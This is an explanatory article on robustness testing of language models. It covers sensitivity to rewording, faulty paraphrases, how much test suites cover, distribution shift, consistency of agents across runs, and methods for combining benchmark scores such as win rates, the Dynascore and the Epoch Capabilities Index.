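| Item | Mean correctness | Squared distance from the overall mean | Variance within the item |
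|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.391 | 0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.172 | 0.0625 |

The item variance is 0.172 and the wording variance is 0.0625. The brittleness share, the part of the total variance due to wording, is therefore 0.0625 / (0.172 + 0.0625), or 27%.

In Brittlebench, this share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each wording only once and could not separate the effect of wording from a model's ordinary randomness. A harsher set of edits would raise every model's share, so the shares can be compared only when models are tested on the same edits.

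A model with a high brittleness share can still be reliable. If a model is right on 95% of the wordings of every item, its items all have the same mean, so the item variance is zero and the brittleness share is 100%. By this measure it looks far worse than the model in the table, which fails one item completely and another half the time.

Doubling the wording variance gives the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of the same item produce different results, which is easier to interpret than the variance itself. This chance is 12.5% for the model in the table and 9.5% for the one that is right 95% of the time, so the second model ranks as more consistent, which is the more sensible order.

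Real models can show the same problem. In Faghih and colleagues' GSM8k results, two wordings of a question gave different results 8% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 23% of the time for Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model. Given the models' average accuracies of 90% and 58%, their brittleness shares are about 43% and 47%. These are almost equal, although the small model changed its result nearly three times as often. GPT-4.1 consistently fails on few questions, so its total variance is low, and a small amount of variance from wording makes up a large part of it.

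### Rerunning a question and rewording it

A model can also give different answers to the same wording of a question. In their follow-up, Faghih and colleagues measured this by giving four models seven wordings of each question and collecting five answers to each wording, with the models' randomness set to a moderate level. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings. Rewording caused more disagreement than rerunning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right.

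Even with randomness turned off, rerunning a question with the same wording changed the result in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly repeatable. A drop of a point or two from a single run, like several in the Brittlebench table, could therefore be partly noise.

Testing a model by repeating one prompt also makes it look more dependable than it will be for users who each word the request differently. When the researchers spread five attempts over five wordings instead of repeating one, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose by 1 to 10 percentage points, and the chance that all five succeeded fell by up to 11.

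### How many of the paraphrases were faulty?

Average accuracy on GSM8k fell for all 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*, by between 3.3 and 6.4 points. Majority-vote accuracy changed much less, ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 3.3. For GPT-4.1, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points and majority-vote accuracy by only 0.4.

Faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern. If one of a problem's eight paraphrases leaves out a number, every model will probably fail on it. That lowers the average, but the other seven still determine the majority answer. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of the GSM8k pairs they examined, the lowest rate of the four datasets. If the other 7.6% were all impossible to answer, a model with 94% accuracy would lose about 7 points. GPT-4.1's drop is smaller, so faulty paraphrases could in principle account for all of it.

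Faulty paraphrases affect all-wordings accuracy even more. If one paraphrase in twenty is faulty and the faults are spread at random, 34% of problems with eight paraphrases will have at least one fault, and even a model that answers every valid paraphrase correctly will score no more than 66%. In practice, faults probably cluster in problems that are hard to rephrase, which would make the effect smaller. The table compares results on GSM8k with those on the harder MATH-500, for GPT-4.1 and for three Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering.

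| Model | GSM8k, original | GSM8k, all wordings | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 70.0% | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 95.2% | 72.6% | 99.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 95.5% | 74.2% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 95.4% | 71.1% | 100% | 93.6% |

A good part of the GSM8k rewordings are probably faulty. It would be odd for models that cope with rewording on difficult mathematics to do badly on reworded school arithmetic, and for all of them to score about the same. GSM8k problems are short stories with several quantities, so a paraphrase has more chances to leave one out. Vendrow and colleagues also found faults in about 9% of their sample of the original problems, and an ambiguous problem may well get different answers in different wordings.

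The paper gives a second set of figures for how often models solved every wording of a GSM8k problem, but its other results rule out the 87.2% listed for GPT-4.1. The model's results on two random wordings of the same problem differed 8% of the time. If a model gets some wordings of a problem right and others wrong, its results on two random wordings will differ at most half the time, so at least about 16% of problems must have had mixed results. If GPT-4.1 had solved every wording of 87.2% of problems and at least one wording of 96.5%, only 9.3% would have had mixed results.

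Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge of the paraphrases, which raised human agreement on GSM8k to about 97.7%. With the stricter checks, the share of problems where the majority vote differed from the original answer changed little for weak models, going from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. It fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers conclude that the pattern stayed the same, but a third to a half of the strongest models' apparent instability on this measure disappeared with better paraphrases. They also plotted average accuracy under the stricter checks and report that its relationship to original accuracy stayed qualitatively the same. Their table gives only the majority-vote results, so it is hard to judge how much of the drop in average accuracy remained.

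The evidence from TruthfulQA is stronger. Annotators agreed with the automatic check on 98% of those pairs. Average accuracy also rose for some models and fell for others, whereas paraphrases that had lost information would mostly lower scores. However, AI judges graded the answers on this dataset, so some flips may come from inconsistent grading.

In the follow-up, where human agreement was 97–98%, four models scored within 2.8 points of each other on the original GSM8k questions, but their all-wordings scores differed by up to 11.1 points. Because every model saw the same paraphrases, faulty ones could lower all four scores but would not easily create a gap that large.

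### Whether reasoning helps

A model that works through a problem in writing may notice a typo or restate a confusing question. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typos, missing stopwords or extra spaces, and found that instructing it to reason step by step helped only slightly.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
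| With written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

Reasoning reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about 15%. The altered questions also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, and this may be why reasoning didn't help more.

The first row of this table also casts doubt on the main Brittlebench results. Claude scored 92% here, and the three edits lowered its score by 2.8 points. In the main experiment it scored 79%, and the same edits lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. This analysis left out questions where the program couldn't extract an answer, and it pooled all the questions, which gives the larger benchmarks more weight. If unreadable answers caused part of the difference, typing noise lowers Claude's accuracy by less than 5.1 points.

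Longer reasoning made a bigger difference for Qwen3 32B on TruthfulQA. Faghih and colleagues found that it raised original accuracy from 65% to 82% and all-wordings accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, from 44% to 70%. All-wordings accuracy was about two-thirds of original accuracy without reasoning and 85% of it with reasoning. The model was scored on somewhat different questions with and without reasoning, because the researchers dropped answers on which the AI judges disagreed, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change.

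The follow-up found a less favorable result on MMLU. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models lowered accuracy on the original wording by 3 points on average, but it lowered the share of questions they got right in every wording by 10.9 points. On 25% of the questions, the models became more likely to answer correctly, while on 32% they became less likely to. Reasoning can therefore make a model more dependable on some tasks and less dependable on others, and a small change in average accuracy may hide most of the effect.

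Faghih and colleagues also had each model paraphrase each question before answering it. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. They describe this as recovering knowledge that the original wording had failed to bring out. For several models, a simpler explanation is that the models attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's correct answers, by contrast, rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in wrong ones.

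### The latest models

Most of these results come from models that were no longer among the most capable by late 2026. Brittlebench used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, and many of the other models are small open ones that researchers can run themselves. Their score drops are therefore a poor guide to how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do on the same questions.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests models' choices instead of their knowledge, looking at when they put protecting a subject ahead of the consequences. The study reworded the test's prompts, kept only the 262 rewrites that two AI judges had approved, and found no statistically reliable shift in how often four models made the protective choice. Other rewordings might still have an effect, the paper cautions. A stable overall rate can also hide many changes on individual prompts. On TruthfulQA, for example,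 Qwen3 1.7B lost 22 answers and gained 22 others.

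## How much of a model's behaviour the suites cover

A robustness suite finds only the failures that its tests can trigger. A model that copes with every rewording may still fail on sarcasm, long documents or a customer who changes their mind mid-conversation. Gui and colleagues write that TextFlint's transformations "cover all aspects of text transformations", while Chen and colleagues, who built the RobTest toolkit, suggest that existing robustness tests are not comprehensive enough.

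Part of the disagreement is about what coverage means. It can mean that a suite contains many tests, that its tests exercise much of what the model does, or that its results predict how the model will fail in use. Ten thousand restaurant reviews with one typing error each are many tests of a single behaviour. If most of the model's failures in use come from sarcastic reviews, the results of those tests predict very little about how it will fail.

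### Counting tasks and datasets

TextFlint's 80 transformations cover 12 tasks in English and Chinese. Ecosyste.ms' *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, a page that tracks the project's code, lists 13 tasks for a later version, and eight kinds of slice instead of four.

Liu and colleagues give different counts in different parts of their paper on ExplainaBoard, a tool that splits a system's score into slices. They report 12 tasks, 50 datasets, 40 languages and more than 400 systems in the abstract, but 9 tasks and 41 datasets in the introduction. Their breakdown by task adds up to 45 datasets and 361 systems. Without machine translation, which they had only recently added, the breakdown comes to 41 datasets, so the introduction is probably out of date. Most of the 40 languages probably come from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark that they also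 added.

The breakdown also shows how uneven the coverage is.

| Task in ExplainaBoard | Datasets | Systems | Attributes for slicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 3 | 74 | 9 |
| Chinese word segmentation | 7 | 64 | 7 |
| Sentiment classification | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| Summarization | 2 | 36 | 7 |
| Natural language inference | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Intention detection | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Intention detection, or working out what a user wants, is one of the 12 tasks, but it has only three systems and one dataset. Sentiment classification has 40 systems but only two ways to break down their results.

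Romanou and colleagues include a table comparing Brittlebench, their 2026 test of prompt changes, with 11 earlier studies and tools. The table has columns for five kinds of change: word-level, prompt-level, instruction-level, paraphrasing and task-specific. Brittlebench has a tick in all five. TextFlint and a tool called POSIX have three each, and none of the others has more than two.

Romanou and colleagues chose the table's columns, so it isn't surprising that their own tool has a tick in every one. The table has no column for adversarial attacks, slices or edits that change the correct answer, all of which TextFlint offers. A tick also doesn't show how much a tool offers, so TextFlint gets only one for 60 task-specific transformations. The table doesn't include CheckList or ExplainaBoard.

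Neither TextFlint nor ExplainaBoard seems to be under active development. Gui and colleagues released the latest version of TextFlint in March 2022, and as of March 2025 Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to its code as September 27, 2022. Liu and colleagues last changed ExplainaBoard's code on March 10, 2023, and Safety CLI, which tracks software packages, lists the latest release on the same day. Two years later, 62 reported issues were still open.

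These dates are for the code, and the websites where the two teams publish results may be better or worse maintained. Old code can still be useful, since a rule for misspelling words still works years later, and researchers tested GPT-3.5 with TextFlint's edits in 2023. The bigger problem is that both tools cover the tasks that mattered to researchers in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

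### More tests or different tests

The user study of CheckList, the tool for writing tests of one ability at a time, helps distinguish how many tests people write from how varied those tests are. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six had no help. Six had a list of abilities to consider, such as handling negation or the order of events. The other six had the list and software that fills templates with words to produce many examples at once. The table gives each group's average per person.

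| | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the list, which raised the number of bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5, although people wrote fewer examples per test. Adding templates increased each person's examples from roughly 50 to roughly 2,700 but added only 0.7 bugs, which could easily be chance with six people in a group. Ribeiro and colleagues note that some participants without templates tested the right idea with too little variety to expose the failure, so quantity probably helped a little.

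A bug here is a test whose failures the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity. Someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again and reached nearly the same totals, which suggests the ratings were not very subjective. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how many bugs the model had altogether, so six could be most of them or a tiny fraction.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment service. The team already had its own tests for negation and emojis, as well as years of customers' bug reports. It thought of about 30 new tests and had time to build about 20. These revealed many bugs the team hadn't known about, though the paper doesn't give a number, and the researchers helped write the tests. The team also thought of some cases the researchers had missed when they designed the list of abilities,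 including hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation such as "I wish it was good".

### Measuring coverage inside the model

Software engineers have a standard measure of coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. This doesn't work for a neural network, because every input runs the same code. Researchers have therefore tried counting neurons, the small units whose values change with the input. They divide the range of values that each neuron took on the training data into equal bins, and count the bins that the tests reach:

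coverage = bins that at least one test reaches / all bins

Suppose a neuron's range of values, 0 to 1, is split into ten equal bins, and three tests give it values of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.71. The tests reach two of the ten bins, so coverage for that neuron is 20%.

Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) adapted this idea to language models in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*. BERT's attention values alone, which determine how much the model draws on one word when it processes another, number about two million, and many are irrelevant to any given task. They therefore trained a filter, called a mask, to find the words and pairs of words that affect the model's predictions, and counted only the bins that those words and pairs reach.

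They used the measure to shorten CheckList's test suites by dropping any new test that reaches no new bins. In their example, the program keeps "I liked the cabin crew" but drops "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft" because they activate the same attention neurons.

Sekhon and colleagues started with 1,500 sentiment tests of each of 23 kinds and removed those that added no coverage. This cut the suites by about 63% on average. They report that the remaining tests also found faults more often, with failure rates 13.78 percentage points higher for BERT and 7.29 points higher for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

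Those two figures are misleading because they use the best of ten filter settings for each kind of test. Averaged over all ten settings, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 points for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's rate fell on 16 of its 23 kinds of test. The most dramatic result was for tests that change people's names, where BERT's failure rate rose from 5% to 100% under the best setting and to 17% on average. A rate of exactly 100% probably means very few tests were left after filtering.

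Removing tests at random would also leave the failure rate about the same. If a filter discards 63% of the tests and the failure rate doesn't change, it has discarded 63% of the failures too. The discarded failures may have been near-duplicates of the ones it kept, but we can't tell because the experiment didn't compare the filter with random removal.

In a separate experiment, Sekhon and colleagues used coverage to choose extra training examples for BERT, and compared this with adding the same number at random. Coverage gave no clear advantage on either task. Accuracy on film reviews was 90.41% with coverage and 90.45% with random selection, and accuracy on duplicate questions was 91.03% and 90.96%, respectively.

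They also measured the coverage of three test sets for natural language inference, which people had written to be progressively harder for models. The first set covered 17.5% of a large RoBERTa model's bins, and all three together covered 18.5%. Even a perfect suite could not reach 100%, because the count of covered bins leaves out those for unimportant words while the total includes them. The result therefore doesn't mean that more than 80% of the model's behavior remains untested. The percentage can be used to compare two suites on the same model, but it has little meaning by itself. Measuring it also requires access to the model's internal values, which the companies that sell the leading models don't provide.

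### Whether passing one test predicts passing another

CheckList's results on duplicate questions suggest that a short suite often can't replace a long one, because a model that passes one test of an ability may fail others. In each of the tests below, the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Pair of questions | Same meaning? | BERT fails | RoBERTa fails |
|---|---|---|---|
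| Is it unhealthy to eat *after* / *before* 10pm? | No | 98% | 34% |
| What was her life *before* / *after* becoming an agent? | No | 100% | 0% |
| How can I become *a person who is not biased* / *a biased person*? | No | 19% | 0% |
| How can I become *a positive person* / *a person who is not negative*? | Yes | 82% | 89% |

Two of the tests are meant to measure whether a model understands the order of events. RoBERTa never failed the one about a person's life before and after a new job, but it failed a third of the time on the one about eating before and after 10pm.

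In the last two rows, BERT answered "different" on 81% of the pairs with different meanings and 82% of those with the same meaning, so these results give no sign that it could tell the two kinds apart. RoBERTa did slightly better, at 100% and 89%. Across the two tests, BERT was right half the time and RoBERTa 56% of the time. A tester who ran only the "biased" test, however, would conclude that RoBERTa handles negation perfectly and that BERT mostly does.

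Sentiment models can fail in the same lopsided way. In Sekhon and colleagues' results, RoBERTa failed only 1% of the tests where a negation should make a sentence negative, as in "I didn't love the food", but 95% of those where it should stop a sentence from being negative, as in "The food is not poor". A model that treats every negation as a sign of negative sentiment would show this pattern. BERT failed 6% of the first kind and 10% of the second. A suite should therefore test both directions of an ability and report the results side by side.

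A score on one slice of a dataset can be equally misleading about an ability. Ribeiro and colleagues found that about 18% of the film-review sentences in a standard sentiment dataset contain a negation. BERT and RoBERTa labeled 91.5% and 93.9% of these correctly, yet both failed simple tests of negation. Real reviews contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can often get them right without understanding the negation. Such a model can still work well for classifying film reviews, but it may fail on short customer comments.

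Passing a simple test also doesn't mean a model will pass harder versions of it. The commercial sentiment services all correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this shows only that the services were not biased enough to fail a very easy test, not that they are fair.

### Whether the tests predict failures on new text

A suite's coverage would be most useful if its results predicted how a model performs on data outside the benchmark. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) provided some of the best evidence on this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They made four new test sets for SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset built from Wikipedia, using the same method as the original. One used other Wikipedia articles, and the rest used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews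 of home and kitchen products. They kept the original instructions and pay for crowd workers, so that little changed except the text. They then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's leaderboard on all four sets, and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

| Source of the new passages | F1 points lost by models, average | F1 points lost by people | Variation between models explained by the SQuAD score |
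|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 99% |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 90% |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 89% |

People scored about the same on Amazon reviews as on the new Wikipedia articles, so the Amazon questions were not much harder to answer. The models scored about 16 points lower on the reviews. Faulty questions don't explain the drop either. When the researchers inspected 1,839 of the more doubtful Amazon questions and removed the bad questions and answers, the models' average score changed by less than a tenth of a point.

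The last column supports using single scores. A model's F1 on SQuAD predicted very well how it would compare with other models on new text. Better models also lost fewer points. On Amazon reviews, a large BERT model lost 11.9 points and an older program called BiDAF lost 21.0. But the SQuAD scores did not show how far scores would fall overall, which was about 4 points on newspaper articles and 17 on product reviews.

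The correlation is so high partly because the models' scores were spread over a wide range, so it is less useful for choosing among the best few. XLNet, which scored highest on SQuAD, came fifth on Amazon. It also lost nearly 10 F1 points on the *New York Times* articles, where BERT lost about 2. The share of its answers that exactly matched the reference fell by 40 points. Miller and colleagues checked whether unusual punctuation characters were to blame, but the drop remained after they replaced those characters.

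#### What slices would have predicted

Miller and colleagues could not predict these losses from scores on slices of the data. They computed each model's score on different types of answer, such as people, places and numbers, and reweighted those scores to match the mix in each new test set. A hospital or bank might use the same calculation to adapt a published benchmark to its own cases.

For Reddit, this reweighting predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the models actually lost 14. Grouping questions by how much their grammar differed from that of the passage predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and grouping them by the kind of reasoning they required predicted almost none. Reweighting assumes that a model's accuracy on each slice stays the same and only the proportions change. Here the models must have become less accurate on the same types of question. Slices by some other property might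 have worked better, but SQuAD's creators had used these properties to describe the difficulty of their questions.

#### What altered tests would have predicted

Miller and colleagues also ran the models on AddSent, an existing set of altered SQuAD questions. Each passage ends with a misleading sentence that resembles the answer without contradicting it. The tester tries up to five such sentences and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most. In a milder version, the tester picks one at random.

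Models' original SQuAD scores explained 73% of the variation in their AddSent scores and 79% on the milder version, compared with at least 89% on the new sources of text. The altered questions therefore measured something that the original score missed. It is harder to tell whether this also shows up in ordinary text. Miller and colleagues did not use the AddSent scores to predict the losses on Reddit and Amazon, though the SQuAD score already explained about nine-tenths of the differences between models there, which left little more to predict.

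TextFlint's version of this edit would have poorly predicted performance on product reviews. The drop in average F1 was about three times the loss on Amazon reviews. The edit also eliminated a newer model's lead over a much older one, whereas on real reviews the older models generally lost more than the newer ones. The edit may still accurately measure what happens when a passage does contain a misleading sentence, as a legal contract or a web page with planted text might.

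This evidence is old, and all of the leaderboard models had learned the task from SQuAD's Wikipedia passages. Current models learn from a much wider range of text and may lose less accuracy when the source changes. Miller and colleagues tested a few models trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one. The best of them did clearly better on Reddit and Amazon passages than its SQuAD score predicted, but many showed little or no improvement.

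The questions in the new test sets also differed from those in real use, because crowd workers wrote them about a passage they had read, whereas a customer asks something because they don't know the answer. To find out whether a suite predicts failures in use, someone would have to compare its scores with a record of a deployed model's mistakes, and usually only the company that runs the model has that record.

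### Long answers, conversations and agents

Most tests in these suites require a label, a short phrase, a number or a small program as the answer. ExplainaBoard includes summaries and translations, but its slices work best when each item has a clear right answer. Much of what people now ask language models to do is quite different from these tasks.

A long answer can be right in many ways, so testers have to rely on human graders or on AI judges, which may themselves be sensitive to wording. In conversations, testers also can't write all the altered messages in advance, because a user's second message depends on the model's reply to the first. A typing error in the opening message may lead to an entirely different conversation, which testers can't compare line by line with the original.

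An agent uses a language model to carry out a series of actions, such as looking up an order, checking the refund policy and issuing the refund. Small weaknesses can add up over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it completes a 50-step task correctly about 61% of the time. If messy input lowers that chance to 98%, it succeeds only about 36% of the time, even though a one-point drop would look like noise in a table of benchmark results. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true loss may be smaller.

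One response is to run every task several times and measure how often all the runs succeed. Tau-bench, a benchmark that the company Sierra released in 2024, popularised this measure as pass^k. It tests a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent passes if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the correct state. For each task, pass^k is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the recorded runs all succeed, and the benchmark averages this over all tasks. The calculation is the same as for a question with several wordings, so a task with 6 successes in 8 runs contributes 21% when k = 4.

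An agent that always completes the same 60% of the tasks has a pass^8 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance of completing each task has a pass^8 below 2%. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but would have to check the second agent's work every time.

When tau-bench came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models, so these figures don't indicate how current agents perform, but they show how much an average over single runs can leave out. Epoch AI's trial on its own office work gave each model one attempt per task, so it could not have detected inconsistency between attempts.

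Pass^k also partly measures an agent's sensitivity to wording, because the simulated customer may phrase the same request differently on each run. A tester can't tell from a low score whether the agent reacted to the customer's words or would have varied anyway. To separate the two, the tester could replay a fixed opening message several times and compare the results with those for reworded openings, as Faghih and colleagues did with single questions. Repeating a task doesn't widen the range of tasks, so an agent that passes all eight runs at an imaginary shop may never have faced a customer who lies.

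## Combining many test results into a decision

A company may have fifty scores for each model from a robustness suite, but it must pick one model for its help desk. Common rules for combining scores can lead to different choices, even with only a few scores. In this invented example, three models take four tests, and each score is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original questions | Typing errors | Rewordings | Long passages |
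|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 80 | 82 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| C | 90 | 82 | 84 | 40 |

The plain mean is the average of the four scores, and the worst case is the lowest. The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged across the tests. The Dynascore, from the leaderboard platform Dynaboard, converts every measure into units of accuracy before averaging.

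| Model | Mean | Worst case | Mean win rate | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 70 | 50% | 81.5 |
| B | 77.3 | 75 | 25% | 75.8 |
| C | 74.0 | 40 | 75% | 82.7 |

A has the highest mean score, although it comes second on every test. B has the highest worst-case score. C has the highest win rate because win rate ignores margins, so its three two-point wins count for more than a 30-point loss.

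As with slices, the weights should match what users will send. If long passages get less than a fifth of the weight of each other test, C has the highest weighted mean. If they get more than 3.2 times the weight, B does. A company that knows only that the right weight is between these limits can choose A without working out the exact figure. Judging by the worst score makes sense when any serious weakness would be unacceptable, but one faulty test can then decide the result.

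### Win rates and extra entries

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Stanford's HELM benchmark, rejects the idea that one way of combining scores could satisfy everyone. HELM's leaderboard still ranked models by their mean win rate over 16 core tests. This rule can combine tests scored in different units because it uses only the order of the models on each test.

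However, a model's win rate depends on which other models take part. Suppose A's developer enters three more versions of A, each slightly worse than A on every test. A now beats four of its five rivals on every test, so its win rate rises to 80%. C stays at 75% and loses the lead, although neither model has changed.

Something similar happened on HELM. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that the benchmark's top two models, from OpenAI and Cohere, switched places depending on whether a smaller Cohere model was included in the ranking. They point out that this can happen without bad intent, because companies often release one model in several sizes.

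Perlitz and colleagues also drew new sets of tests at random from those in HELM, and the top two models changed places 22% of the time. Counting each dataset separately, instead of grouping related ones, reduced this to 14%. Using only a tenth of the questions hardly changed the ranking. For a fixed budget, adding more kinds of test therefore does more to make the ranking reliable than adding more questions of the same kind.

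At least one later HELM leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), reports a mean score instead. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, according to its software page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### What users pay for

A ranking by accuracy leaves out most of the other things that matter to a customer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, analyze this using utility, the economic term for the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat the leaderboard as an imaginary consumer whose utility depends only on a model's rank, and compare its utility with that of the people who use the models.

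If a model's accuracy rises from 85% to 88% without overtaking a rival, its rank stays the same, but its users see a fifth fewer errors. A model's size, energy use and delay also burden users, but most leaderboards don't count them. Users benefit when a model handles unfamiliar text or treats different groups of people equally well, but neither improves its rank on an ordinary test.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that developers built more efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its language understanding. But market pressure probably does less to correct a lack of robustness, because customers quickly notice when a model is slow or expensive but may not discover that it isn't robust until something goes wrong.

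They propose that leaderboards publish each model's size, speed, energy use and results for the worst-served group, and let each user choose how to weight them. Ethayarajh then helped build a leaderboard that works this way.

### How the Dynascore works

Adding accuracy to gigabytes of memory makes no sense without an exchange rate. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, estimate one from the models already on the leaderboard. They sort the models by performance, which is the main score for the task. For each pair of neighbors, they divide the difference in the other measure by the difference in performance, ignoring signs. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate, which they call the average marginal rate of substitution. If it is 0.5 gigabytes per point of accuracy, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. The score is then:

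Dynascore = sum over all measures of (weight × value / exchange rate)

By default, performance gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest equally. Measures where less is better are first reversed, so memory used, for example, becomes memory saved.

In the invented table, let accuracy on the original questions be the performance measure. The order is C, A, B, with gaps of 2 and 8 points. On typing errors, the corresponding gaps are 2 and 4, so the exchange rate is the average of 2/2 and 4/8, or 0.75. Rewordings have the same rate. On long passages, the gaps are 30 and 5, so the rate is the average of 30/2 and 5/8, or about 7.8. C's score is:

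½ × 90 + ⅙ × (82/0.75 + 84/0.75 + 40/7.8) ≈ 82.7

C wins because the exchange rate is so high that its 30-point deficit against A on long passages lowers its score by only 0.6 points. The method gives each point of a quality little weight when models of similar accuracy differ widely on it, on the assumption that developers will give up a lot of that quality for a little accuracy. This assumption is often wrong for a robustness test, since the developers may not have known about the weakness. Ma and colleagues say that their rates are only a starting point for users to adjust.

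The conversion keeps the Dynascore the same whether speed is measured per second or per minute, which a plain mean would not do. It also avoids a problem with z-scores, which measure each model's distance from the average in standard deviations. A ranking by average z-score put T5, a capable model that uses a lot of memory, below a program that always gave the most common answer in the inference task.

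Dynaboard measured robustness by changing inputs with TextFlint, mostly adding typing errors and small paraphrases, and counting how often a model's predictions stayed the same. A program that always gives the same answer scores 100% on this measure and on Dynaboard's fairness measure, which swaps names and gendered words. On sentiment analysis, such a program had a slightly higher Dynascore (57.9) than the small, fast classifier FastText (57.4), although its F1 was only 36 compared with FastText's 53.

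Apart from such cases, the default weights hardly changed the rankings. Across Dynaboard's four tasks, ranking the models by Dynascore instead of performance swaps only two pairs of adjacent models. On the inference task, the performance half of the score separates the five main models by 2.4 points, while the other four measures together separate them by about 0.1. A user who cares about memory or robustness therefore has to change the weights, which Dynaboard allows.

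The exchange rates also change whenever someone adds a model. Ma and colleagues warn that a Dynascore has no meaning outside its leaderboard, and ask anyone who quotes one to give the dataset, the weights and the date.

### The case for a single number

The rule for combining results would matter little if the same models were best at everything, and to a considerable extent they are. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks in its collection rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation rank a pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks of the same kind.

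Researchers can also look for a few hidden factors behind all the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on all the others. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored higher on it if they were strong at agent tasks but weak at vision and some mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

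Studies differ on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), with a study by Ilić from the same year, which found only one. Even three would be far fewer than the dozens of scores in a typical suite.

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the idea of a single factor into practice. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, its statistical model places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. For a model with ability c, the expected score is roughly:

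score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it 88%. The software estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, so models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of their tests overlap. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks this way, and according to its explanation of the index, a model needs results on at least four.

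Unlike a win rate, this index uses the size of each difference and can compare a new model with one from years ago that took mostly easier tests. For a buyer who knows little about how the model will be used, a high index value is probably better evidence than a win on any single benchmark.

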